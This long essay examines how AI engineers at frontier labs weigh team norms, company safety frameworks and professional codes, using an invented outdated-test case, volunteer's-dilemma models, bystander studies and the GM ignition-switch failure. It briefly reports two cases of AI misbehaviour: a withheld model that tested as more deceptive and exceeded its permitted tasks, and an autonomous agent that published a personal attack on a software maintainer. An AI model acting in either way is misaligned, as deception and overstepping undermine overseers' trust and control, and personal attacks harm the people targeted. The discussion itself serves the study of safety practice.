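# Team-level and organisation-wide safety commitments among AI engineers

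## The safety commitments an AI engineer works under

AI engineers build, train, test and ship artificial intelligence systems. Like engineers in older industries, they have safety duties from several sources. Their immediate colleagues expect certain habits, their employer has written policies, and they owe duties to their profession and the public that no employer enforces. These duties usually agree, but they conflict under pressure, typically when a deadline is close and a safety step takes longer than planned. The stakes are highest at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a single release there can reach an enormous number of people within days.

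Researchers have only recently begun to study AI engineers directly, mostly by interviewing them. Most of the evidence on how people handle competing safety duties comes instead from experiments in psychology and economics, field studies of industrial safety, and accident investigations.

### Three levels of commitment

The smallest level is the team, the people who work together daily under the same immediate manager. For example, a team of eight might run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Before anyone sends results onward, a second person reads them. No policy requires this, but new members learn it in their first week, when somebody asks who has read their results.

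An organisation-wide commitment is a safety promise or rule that binds everyone in a company. At frontier labs the main one is the safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, the company must run automated tests on every covered model before deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine had set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May 2026, partly to meet that law, and kept the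 Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

A community-wide obligation is a duty that an engineer owes to a profession, the public or humanity, and that no employer or manager imposes. The standard example is a professional code of ethics, such as the one in which the Association for Computing Machinery, an international computing society, asks its members to keep the public good at the centre of their work. However, an AI engineer needs no licence and can spend a whole career without joining the society or reading its code. Public appeals also belong at this level, although they can be hard to distinguish from company commitments. More than 1,100 AI company employees backed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, yet a few weeks later Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described it as a letter that the frontier companies had joined forces to sign.

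The broader commitments here seem to be enforced less. The code of ethics covers everyone a model might affect, but if an engineer ignores it, probably no one will ever mention it to them. Colleagues will notice within hours if someone stops using a second reader, who guards against one narrow kind of mistake.

### The basic terms

A *team norm* is an unwritten rule about what members of a team do and expect of one another. If everyone on the evaluation team happens to double-check results but nobody would mind a colleague stopping, double-checking isn't a team norm, because the members don't expect it of one another.

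*Identification* is how much a person counts membership of a group as part of who they are. An engineer can identify strongly with the evaluation team, weakly with the company, and hardly at all with a profession.

*Voice* means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, such as the manager who signs off the tests, rather than just complaining to a friend.

*Corner-cutting* is knowingly skipping or weakening a safety step to save time, effort or money. An engineer who tests the wrong version of a model by accident has made a mistake, but it becomes corner-cutting if the engineer finds out and lets the result stand so that the launch can go ahead.

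*Safety climate* is workers' shared perception of how much safety counts when it competes with speed or output. The usual academic definition, which Griffin and Curcuruto take from the psychologist Dov Zohar, is broader and covers shared perceptions of an organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. ISHN's *Better to understand your safety climate*, a trade magazine's account of Zohar's work, adds the parts most relevant here, which are the priority employees think safety has and whether they see safe behaviour being supported. Staff at almost any frontier lab would agree that their company has safety policies, but they might disagree a good deal about whether holding up a launch would earn them thanks or irritation.

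People often use "safety culture" to mean safety climate, but the phrase, which spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, has a broader meaning. *Assessing the state of organizational safety* describes climate as a snapshot of perceptions, attitudes and beliefs, which researchers typically measure with a questionnaire. Culture is the more enduring set of underlying values, norms and assumptions, and measuring it requires an in-depth investigation of how people in the organisation interact. Washburn makes a similar distinction in *Measuring and Promoting Safety Culture*.

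People use "culture" even more loosely in public argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He may well be right, but the claim is hard to test in that form. Researchers can use a climate survey to ask each team what would happen to someone who delayed a launch, and two teams may give different answers. Climate is therefore the more useful idea for comparing teams under one company policy.

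### Who does what in a frontier lab, and who can delay a release

Frontier labs are organised differently, but their teams do broadly the same kinds of work. Research teams design and train models. Product teams turn a trained model into something people can use, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, and usually feel the most pressure to meet the launch date. Evaluation teams test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Safety teams train models to refuse harmful requests, build filters and monitoring, and study how to keep more capable systems under control.

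The boundaries between safety teams change often. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI had a Preparedness team that looked for dangerous capabilities and passed its findings to a Safety Systems team for existing products such as ChatGPT and a Superalignment team for future superintelligent models. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the next year. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor deployed models, and send what they learn back to "upstream" safety teams. By 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed separate heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security, compliance and legal affairs among those who could propose changes to it.

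OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages for a model: research in sealed-off computing environments, practical use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. The model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

Very few people have formal power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides. Company leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can decide without its recommendation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding one. The board of directors can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, as Business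 Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported, but the advisory group and the committee still appear in the company's November account.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, the chief executive makes the decision together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The board normally hears of their decision afterwards. But the board and a separate trust that elects some of the directors must both approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose much of the same risk.

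Ordinary engineers have no vote in either company's procedure, but the information they have can be enough to influence a decision. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that it behaved more deceptively than the previous model and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that traces the decision to concerns researchers raised during that testing. Those researchers had bad results to cite. An engineer who doubts whether a test with a good result should count is in a weaker position.

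### An invented case: the outdated test

In this invented case, a frontier lab plans to release a model on Thursday. Its safety framework requires a test of how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The evaluation team has run the test, and the result was well below the threshold. On Tuesday an engineer on the team, acting as second reader, sees that the log lists a version of the model from three weeks earlier. A research team has trained the model further since then, mostly to make it better at following instructions. The colleague who ran the test is the engineer's friend, and their manager has already signed off on the result. A full rerun would take four days.

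The engineer has no evidence that the model is dangerous. Most likely a rerun would give much the same answer.

When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, it listed a near-final version and the released one in the *Scope of testing* section of the accompanying safety document. OpenAI described the changes between them as incremental, mainly better formatting and instruction following, and judged that the earlier risk results still applied. When people complained about low scores, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, said the tests had used an earlier version that followed instructions less well. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, took this to mean that the document described a substantially worse model than the one people received. If Roon was right, the change OpenAI called incremental was large enough to affect the scores.

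Anthropic has faced a related complaint. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* wrote that the company had an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and had been advised not to deploy that snapshot. The commenter found it strange that Anthropic did not then bring Apollo back to test the final version.

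Whether an old test covers a newer version of a model is a technical question, and published rules allow either answer. Under the Preparedness Framework, a fine-tuned version of a model that stayed below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless someone has reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the release of an updated model may prompt a lighter round of testing. So a colleague who tells the engineer that "it's basically the same model" could be right. But when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework applies to a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. If the fictional lab has the same arrangement, the team has no authority to settle the question itself on Tuesday night, even if its answer is correct.

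The engineer has at least seven options.

| What the engineer can do | Who bears the cost this week | Who bears the cost if the newer version is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Nobody | Users and the public, and later whoever signed off the test |
| Tell the colleague privately and leave it there | The colleague, in embarrassment and extra work | The public, if the colleague does nothing |
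| Run a shortened test before Thursday | The engineer and the colleague, in two late nights | The public, if the short test misses what the full one would catch |
| Send the advisory group a written case that the old result still holds | The engineer, in a few hours' work; the group, in a rushed review | The public, and those who put their names to the argument |
| Ask the manager for a full rerun and a delay | The team, the product staff and the company; the engineer's standing may suffer | Mainly the company, which has to fix or shelve the model |
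| Report the problem over the manager's head | The engineer, in lost trust within the team; the manager, in awkward questions | Mainly the company, if someone acts by Thursday |
| Go to a regulator or a journalist | The engineer, perhaps with the job; the company, in reputation | The public, unless outsiders act before Thursday |

Almost every option except silence causes trouble within days for someone the engineer knows, while any harm from silence would fall on strangers and will probably never happen. A rerun that confirms the old result may even leave the engineer worse off, because the delay then looks like a waste of time and one person can be blamed for it. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose between recipients, but anonymity helps less than it seems to. In a team of eight where two or three people have read the log, a manager can guess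 who sent the report.

Delays also affect colleagues outside the team. While OpenAI was bringing training runs up to new safety requirements in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, acknowledged that staff could not proceed with their work until the runs complied, according to Business Today. The LessWrong post *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a response to the o1 episode, starts from this kind of burden. It proposes tests so painless that even researchers sceptical of AI safety would see no downside to running them. This is one writer's opinion, but it fits the invented case fairly well, since the engineer would hardly face a dilemma if the full rerun took four hours.

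The case raises three questions. The first is whether large, diffuse obligations motivate individuals, since the test exists to protect members of the public whom the engineer will never meet. The second is how team norms shape conduct. The engineer found the problem only because team members read one another's results, yet the same team may also expect its members not to embarrass each other two days before a launch. The third is when local loyalty protects corner-cutting. It is ordinary decency to shield a friend from blame for an honest mistake, but doing so by leaving the wrong result on file is corner-cutting, and on Tuesday evening the engineer may find it hard to tell which is going on.

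## How responsibility weakens as groups grow and work is divided

In the invented case, the engineer was one of two or three people who had read the log with the wrong model version in it. If ten people had read it, more of them could have spoken up, but each would have had more reason to leave that to somebody else.

Psychologists often attribute this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could act instead. Economists tend to attribute it to free riding, in which people may care just as much but would prefer someone else to take on the burden. Under either explanation, each person does less as the group grows. Whether the group as a whole does less is a separate question, and the evidence on it is more encouraging than the theory.

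### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) presents the standard model of free riding in such cases. Each of n people gains a benefit V if at least one of them acts. Those who act each lose c, which is less than V, and the others lose nothing. Everyone decides at the same time, without discussion.

Someone who is alone will act, because V − c is better than nothing. In a group, acting is the better choice only if no one else will act. If someone else will, a member who abstains still gets V and avoids losing c.

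The game has stable outcomes in which exactly one person acts and the rest abstain, but the players have no way to agree on who that should be. Theorists therefore usually study the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing it. Let q be the probability that a given person abstains. Acting is worth V − c for certain. Abstaining is worth V unless all n − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). People will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same on average:

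V − c = V × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/V, so each person abstains with probability

q = (c/V)^(1/(n−1))

and nobody at all acts with probability

q^n = (c/V)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose everyone who has read the outdated log puts the value of having it reported at five times the personal burden of reporting it, so that c/V = 0.2.

| People who have read the log | Chance that each one reports it | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports it |
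|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 50 | 3% | 1.6 | 19% |

Fifty readers produce about as many reports on average as two do, but they more often leave a problem unreported. This happens because they choose independently, so sometimes three of them report the same problem and sometimes none do. The chance that nobody reports a problem never rises above c/V, which is 20% in this example, however large the group becomes.

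The equilibrium is also inefficient for the group. Since acting and abstaining are worth the same, each person gets V − c on average, the same as if they always acted. If the group could pick one person to act, that person would get V − c and everyone else would get V.

The model leaves out much that matters in an office. Colleagues can talk, and someone might settle the matter in a minute by asking "has anyone told the manager?" Reporting the log is also harder for an engineer whose friend ran the test than for someone who barely knows him. In the model, everybody is sure that there is a problem and that one report will fix it, whereas a real manager may ignore the first report. Nobody in the model enjoys helping, feels ashamed of keeping quiet, or acts because they identify with the team or the company.

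For AI work, the model's most important omission may be the source of V, the benefit each engineer gets if someone speaks up. A valid test mainly benefits the public, and an engineer gains from it only to the extent that they care about those people or about the company's reputation. If engineers would gain less than they would lose by speaking up, the model predicts that no one will do so at any group size, even in a group of one.

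### Laboratory and workplace tests

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. However, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteers, whereas the theory predicts that they would be more likely to.

*Application*, an online textbook chapter that re-analyses their data, helps explain how both can be true. A player earned 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. In equilibrium, 75% of players should volunteer in pairs and 12% in groups of twelve. The chapter fits a model to the actual choices, allowing for some erratic behaviour, and estimates the rates at 67% and 20%. The difference between 12% and 20% compounds across twelve people, so nobody volunteers about 22% of the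 time at the lower rate but only about 7% at the higher one.

In those groups, the benefit of volunteering was a cash payment to the players themselves. An engineer who reports a bad test mostly helps someone else. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes an experiment on helping others. One participant, the "victim", started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody stepped in. The "bystanders" each had 24 points, and the first to help gave up 4 of them. Each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had.

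With one bystander, 61% chose to help immediately. That fell to 18% with two bystanders and 11% with four. The share who would never help rose much less, from 25% to 29% and then 35%, so the presence of others mostly made people wait. Campos-Mercade takes this as a sign of free riding, because people who had stopped feeling responsible would have had no reason to plan to help later.

Victims were nevertheless more likely to get help when there were more bystanders. Someone eventually helped 75% of victims with one bystander, 93% of those with two and 98% of those with four. About three in ten participants never helped anyone, and sometimes a victim's only bystander was one of them.

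The delay could still matter a great deal at an AI company. On Tuesday evening, three engineers are all willing to act, and each plans to speak up if nobody else has by Thursday morning. But the full rerun takes four days, and by Thursday a manager's easiest option is to let the release go ahead.

Philpot (2020) points out that a lower chance of each individual helping does not determine the chance that at least one person will help. In an experiment reported in *Revisiting the Bystander Effect* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2017), participants could give money to a recipient. They gave less often when others could also give, but the recipient ended up with more money.

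In a second paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) proposes a rule for when adding people helps. A group is less likely than one person to produce the good outcome if most individuals would do the right thing alone, and more likely if most would not. This seems a sensible way to think about second readers. If nearly every engineer would report an outdated log as its only reader, adding nine more readers mainly gives each of them an excuse not to. If few would, the extra readers raise the odds of including someone stubborn enough to report it. It is unclear which case describes a typical evaluation team, and the answer probably differs between teams in the same company.

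Some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a group a $10 bonus except for one unlucky member. Any of the others could give up $1, or $4 in some sessions, so that the unlucky member received $9 or $6, the same amount the helper kept. Between 15% and 36% of participants, depending on the session, volunteered at the first possible moment, even though someone else might have paid if they had waited.

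When helping cost $1, announcing the helpers' names raised the share of these eager volunteers from 22% to 36%. At $4 it made little difference. The higher price also roughly doubled the share of people who refused to help even when nobody else could, from 21% to 40% in the anonymous sessions. Public recognition in the laboratory meant approval, but an engineer who holds up a launch may be recognised with disapproval, which would discourage volunteers.

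Of these experiments, the one in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) is the closest to ordinary employment. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people through an online job platform to rate forum comments for hate speech. After the first batch, workers could volunteer to rate a second. If at least one member of a team did so, every member received a €0.90 bonus. The researchers told each worker that the team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

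Between 51% and 55% of the workers volunteered, with no significant difference between team sizes. A replication with 2,733 people gave almost the same result. The workers did care about the money and the effort, since 68% volunteered when the bonus depended only on their own choice and 27% did when there was no bonus.

Workers who thought that a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, although in Diekmann's game that belief is a reason to abstain. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to seem lazy to themselves or to their employer. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them at random, so the pattern may also arise because willing people assume others are like them. If Hillenbrand and colleagues' explanation is right, a team norm of speaking up could partly sustain itself, because members who expect it of each other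 would have an extra reason to speak up.

In a follow-up with 338 workers, Hillenbrand and colleagues also tested whether the purpose of the work mattered. When workers heard that nobody would use the second batch of ratings, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of three to 55% in teams of thirty. When they heard that researchers would use it, volunteering fell from 73% to 64%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that a sense of purpose may make people less strategic. That is plausible, but falls of seventeen and nine points are not very far apart in a sample of this size. Safety testing has an obvious purpose, but an engineer who regards rerunning a test as a formality is in much the same position as the workers whose ratings nobody would use.

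### Bystanders, danger and ambiguity

Psychologists have mostly studied the same question by staging emergencies. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from experiments going back to the 1960s, with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of other people reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), which researchers usually consider a small to medium effect.

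The effect varied a lot around this average. It was weaker when the situation looked dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more aroused and readier to help. Other bystanders can also be useful when the helper might need physical support.

In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, as The Psychologist describes it, the presence of another bystander reduced helping much more when an attacker was small than when he was large. Participants saw a man start to become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with another apparent participant beside them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

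The outdated test has more in common with the skinny man. There is no visible victim, the model is probably fine, and the mistake is a line in a log. The OpenAI researchers whose test results preceded the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra had much clearer evidence that something was wrong. On the other hand, the members of an evaluation team know each other well, which tends to reduce the effect in the bystander studies. That finding may not carry over, because those studies mostly involved helping someone against an outsider or an accident, while in the invented case a report would embarrass a member of the team.

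Campos-Mercade lists two other explanations psychologists give for the bystander effect, both of which require some uncertainty about whether anything is wrong. One is the fear of looking foolish by raising a false alarm. The other is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which each person takes the others' calm as evidence that there is no problem. If three engineers notice the version number and all say nothing, each may conclude that the other two have checked and found it acceptable. The experiment with points deliberately removed this uncertainty by showing everyone exactly what the victim was losing, so its results may understate how much a group can inhibit people when the danger is hard to judge.

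### Shared effort and public goods

Much safety work needs sustained effort from many people, but if eight people review the same safety report, each may read it less carefully than they would alone. Psychologists call this *social loafing*.

Karau and Williams reviewed 78 studies of social loafing in 1993. They found it "moderate in magnitude and generalizable across tasks and subject populations", as quoted in Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*. The average effect was about 0.44 standard deviations. The typical experiment compares people working alone with people whose output the researchers pool, on tasks such as clapping, shouting or listing ideas. People loafed less when they expected someone to evaluate their individual contribution and when the task meant something to them.

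People can also put in less effort when they expect a colleague to slack off. Simply Psychology describes an experiment in which Kerr paired participants with a partner they believed was capable but lazy. The participants cut their own effort sharply, even though the task needed it. One careless reviewer could perhaps lower the standard of a whole review in this way, if the others notice.

Few of these tasks resemble technical work, and a clapping experiment doesn't measure how much attention a professional pays to a safety report. But the point about visibility applies easily to technical work. When eight reviewers share one document and one deadline, nobody can tell who read the appendix unless each reviewer signs for a section. This is one reason to give every check a named owner.

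Economists study shared contributions with *public goods games*. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot, which pays out to every member. Free riders do best individually because they keep their tokens and still share in the pot. In 1994, Isaac, Walker and Williams found that free riding need not get worse as groups grow. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite this work as evidence that larger groups can sometimes do better.

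A public goods experiment compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. In one version, a player could keep a token worth 1 or contribute it, which paid 0.30 to every member of the group, including the player. Contributing therefore cost the player 0.70 whatever the group size, but it produced a total of 1.20 in a group of 4 and 30 in a group of 100. The groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. When each contributed token paid 0.75 to every member, group size made no clear difference. Many participants in the large groups were students playing for extra course credit, so the stakes were unusual.

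Martinez-Martinez and Normann found the opposite pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. They kept the payoffs for the main outcomes constant as they added players, and cooperation fell. They attribute this to players being less sure of what the others would do.

The results are consistent if the effect of group size depends on whether new members bring additional benefits. In the public goods game, each extra member also gained from every contribution, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma an extra member was mainly another person who might defect. A safety test is closer to the prisoner's dilemma in this respect, because the number of people a valid test protects depends on how many use the model, not on how many engineers have read the log. The finding of Isaac and his colleagues is therefore good evidence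 that large groups do not inevitably free ride, but only weak evidence that a larger safety team will try harder.

### When nobody's part includes the problem

In all these experiments, the participants know that something needs to be done, but people in a company often don't, because each sees only part of the work. Responsibility can then disappear without anyone free riding.

The outdated test could have happened like this. The research team improves the model and announces the new version in its own chat channel. The evaluation team tests the version it received three weeks ago and reports the result accurately. The product team sees a completed test and plans the launch. Each team has done its job as it understands it, but it was nobody's job to check that the tested model and the launched model were the same. Nobody has cut corners before the second reader notices the mismatch.

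Dividing work also helps, because a company with an evaluation team does not have to wait for a volunteer to run the tests. This removes the volunteer's dilemma within each part of the work, but the risk is then concentrated where work passes from one team to another.

Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about published guidelines for responsible AI. Many did not think the questions in the guidelines were theirs to answer. They built or adapted one module, and often thought the ethical work belonged to whoever came before or after them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes more generally that people in such a chain may take responsibility only for the components they directly control, and ignore harm that arises elsewhere.

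Their attitude is partly reasonable, because someone who writes a general tool for sorting images cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with it. Modular work may well both narrow engineers' sense of responsibility and give them a respectable reason to avoid work they didn't want anyway, but it is hard to tell from interviews how much it does of each.

Even engineers who take full responsibility for their own component can miss a danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies in an AI supply chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when separate components interact. A filter may work well with the model its makers designed it for but badly with the next one, and neither team would find this by testing its own part. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes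 the aftermath of a failure as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make the failure hard to trace and each participant can plausibly blame another.

Much of this literature concerns separate companies, divided by contracts and trade secrets. Teams inside one frontier lab share a chief executive and can read each other's documents more easily. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent study, covers both situations. It reviewed 15 papers and re-analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them in technical roles, to look for conditions under which nobody can be held to account for harm an AI system causes.

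Nguyen and colleagues found 20 such conditions. One is the spread of responsibility across roles, teams and levels of management within an organisation, until no single person can answer for the result. Another is the same spread between organisations. The interviews contained 23 passages about the first and 24 about the second, although the researchers warn that these counts do not measure how common the problems are. A machine-learning engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying "I am just using someone else's component".

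Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene. An example would be a second reader whose name appears on a test report but who cannot delay the launch. This theme is rarer in the interviews, with three passages, but it may be more familiar inside a frontier lab.

Nguyen and colleagues are fairly optimistic about single organisations. They think some gaps cannot be closed, such as nobody being able to meaningfully punish an AI system. But they think existing measures could solve the spread of responsibility within a company, by allocating duties clearly and recording who did what. Their study is about whether anyone can be held to account, so it cannot show whether engineers are less careful when nobody can be. The original interviewers were also working on a broader project and did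 not ask about each of these conditions.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may make responsibility harder to trace. Nguyen and colleagues apply their framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a software library after its code was rejected. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. A frontier lab would presumably know which employee had started an agent, but it might have more trouble working out who should have checked the work if that agent had delegated it to several other agents.

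*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023. One participant, whom the paper calls Simon, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits" and said that no one had full accountability for the whole process. When asked who should decide between conflicting goals, such as accuracy and fairness, participants consistently pointed to people and institutions other than their own. Even a participant in a senior AI policy position saw his role as informing the people who would choose.

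There were exceptions. A developer called Manish insisted that his peers could not ignore problems and blame the data. Another participant, Erik, blocked a government project to automate scholarship decisions, although his company stood to gain from it. The sample was broad. Simon, for example, sold customer-service software, and most participants did work far removed from frontier models. The study therefore shows that passing responsibility along is a common way of talking in the industry, but it is weaker evidence of what safety engineers do in their daily work.

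An organisation-wide commitment might even add to the problem. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, interviewed 19 software practitioners about the AI tools they used at work. Some were not especially worried about security and privacy, often because their company had comprehensive measures for managing those risks. This could be sensible if the measures are good. But an engineer who assumes that the safety framework will catch an outdated test is relying largely on other engineers, some of whom may be assuming the same thing.

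### The General Motors ignition switch

Before General Motors recalled its small cars in 2014, some people knew about a defect and left it to others, while others each knew only part of the problem. The company eventually recalled about 2.6 million of these cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the defect, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124. Some of its engineers had known for about a decade that the cars could stall. The board hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

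His 2014 report describes two habits that employees had names for. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting nodded in agreement with a plan, then left with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was someone else's.

The nod looks like a volunteer's dilemma, since everybody in the room knew about the problem and any of them could have followed it up. It may be worse than silence, because people leaving a meeting full of nods can believe that somebody has taken on the job, whereas a person who hears no one offer to help at least knows that it is still open. Witnesses repeatedly told Valukas that they had raised the switch problem and proposed a solution, which then got no further than a committee. He struggled to establish who had made the decisions.

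Divided knowledge did at least as much damage. The engineers who handled complaints about stalling treated it as a customer convenience issue, because drivers could still steer and brake with some effort. They did not realise that turning the switch also turned off the airbags. Other employees investigated crashes in which airbags had failed to open, but for years they did not trace the failures to the switch. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a crash report in 2007.

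In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version, but the part number stayed the same. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures were concentrated in the older cars, but found no record of a change that would explain this. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who died in one of the cars compared old and new switches and found the difference.

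Group size and division of labour do not fully explain this. Valukas also blamed particular people, and GM dismissed 15 employees. He cleared the most senior executives, and critics pointed out that his law firm had previously worked for GM. People also study this case because it went badly. Other defects presumably went through the same committees to someone who dealt with them, but nobody commissioned reports on those.

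Frontier labs have an advantage over GM because their safety frameworks specify who decides whether to release a model. But the chief executive who makes that decision relies on test results from several levels below. If a research team retrained a model without changing its name, the old result would appear to cover the new version. Reviewers would have as little reason to check again as GM's investigators had when they saw the same part number.

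## Whether professional codes, company missions and public appeals move engineers

An engineer who spots a problem that nobody is assigned to fix may act on it out of duty to the profession, belief in the company's mission or concern for the public. Appeals to these motives clearly lead some people to sign letters and a few to give up their jobs. There is much less evidence that such appeals change engineers' daily work.

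### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the most direct test, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked each to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

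Everyone then responded to 11 short vignettes, each describing a dilemma and offering two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers adapted most of them from questions programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, the developer could download company data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an inspection.

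The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code and 21 of the 56 who did not would have built the test-evading software.

The code may still have an effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more in the share choosing a given answer. On the vignette about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who didn't. That gap could easily be chance, but a real effect of that size would matter to a company, and the study would usually miss it. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. In one, more than 80% of professionals in both groups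 chose to stay late at the office.

The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general reminder. This is a harder test than comparing the text with no reminder.

The study measured what people said they would do. Choosing the ethical answer on a questionnaire is easy, so a code that fails to change even stated intentions seems unlikely to change conduct two days before a launch. But a code might help mainly by giving an engineer something to point to when a manager asks for something improper, and a questionnaire doesn't put anyone in that position. Reading a code once is also a much weaker influence than a profession could exert through years of training and the threat of losing a licence.

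The experiment loosely repeated a 1998 study by Cleek and Leonard, who found no significant effect of corporate codes on business students. McNamara and colleagues also list several experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. The evidence on codes is mixed, and the result for software developers is among the more discouraging. In an announcement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill called maintaining the code admirable but asked what the profession could do to actually promote ethical behaviour.

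Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them would have built the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that vivid cases may influence developers more than principles do. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

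Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew before the study that the ACM had a code of ethics, although 100 said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

### Attachment to the team and to the company

Colleagues may influence an engineer more than a code does because the engineer feels closer to them. In *Foci of attachment in organizations*, Riketta and Van Dick (2005) combined earlier studies of employees' identification and commitment, and found that employees were on average more attached to their workgroup than to their organisation.

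This is hardly surprising, since people see their teammates every day and may never meet most of the company.

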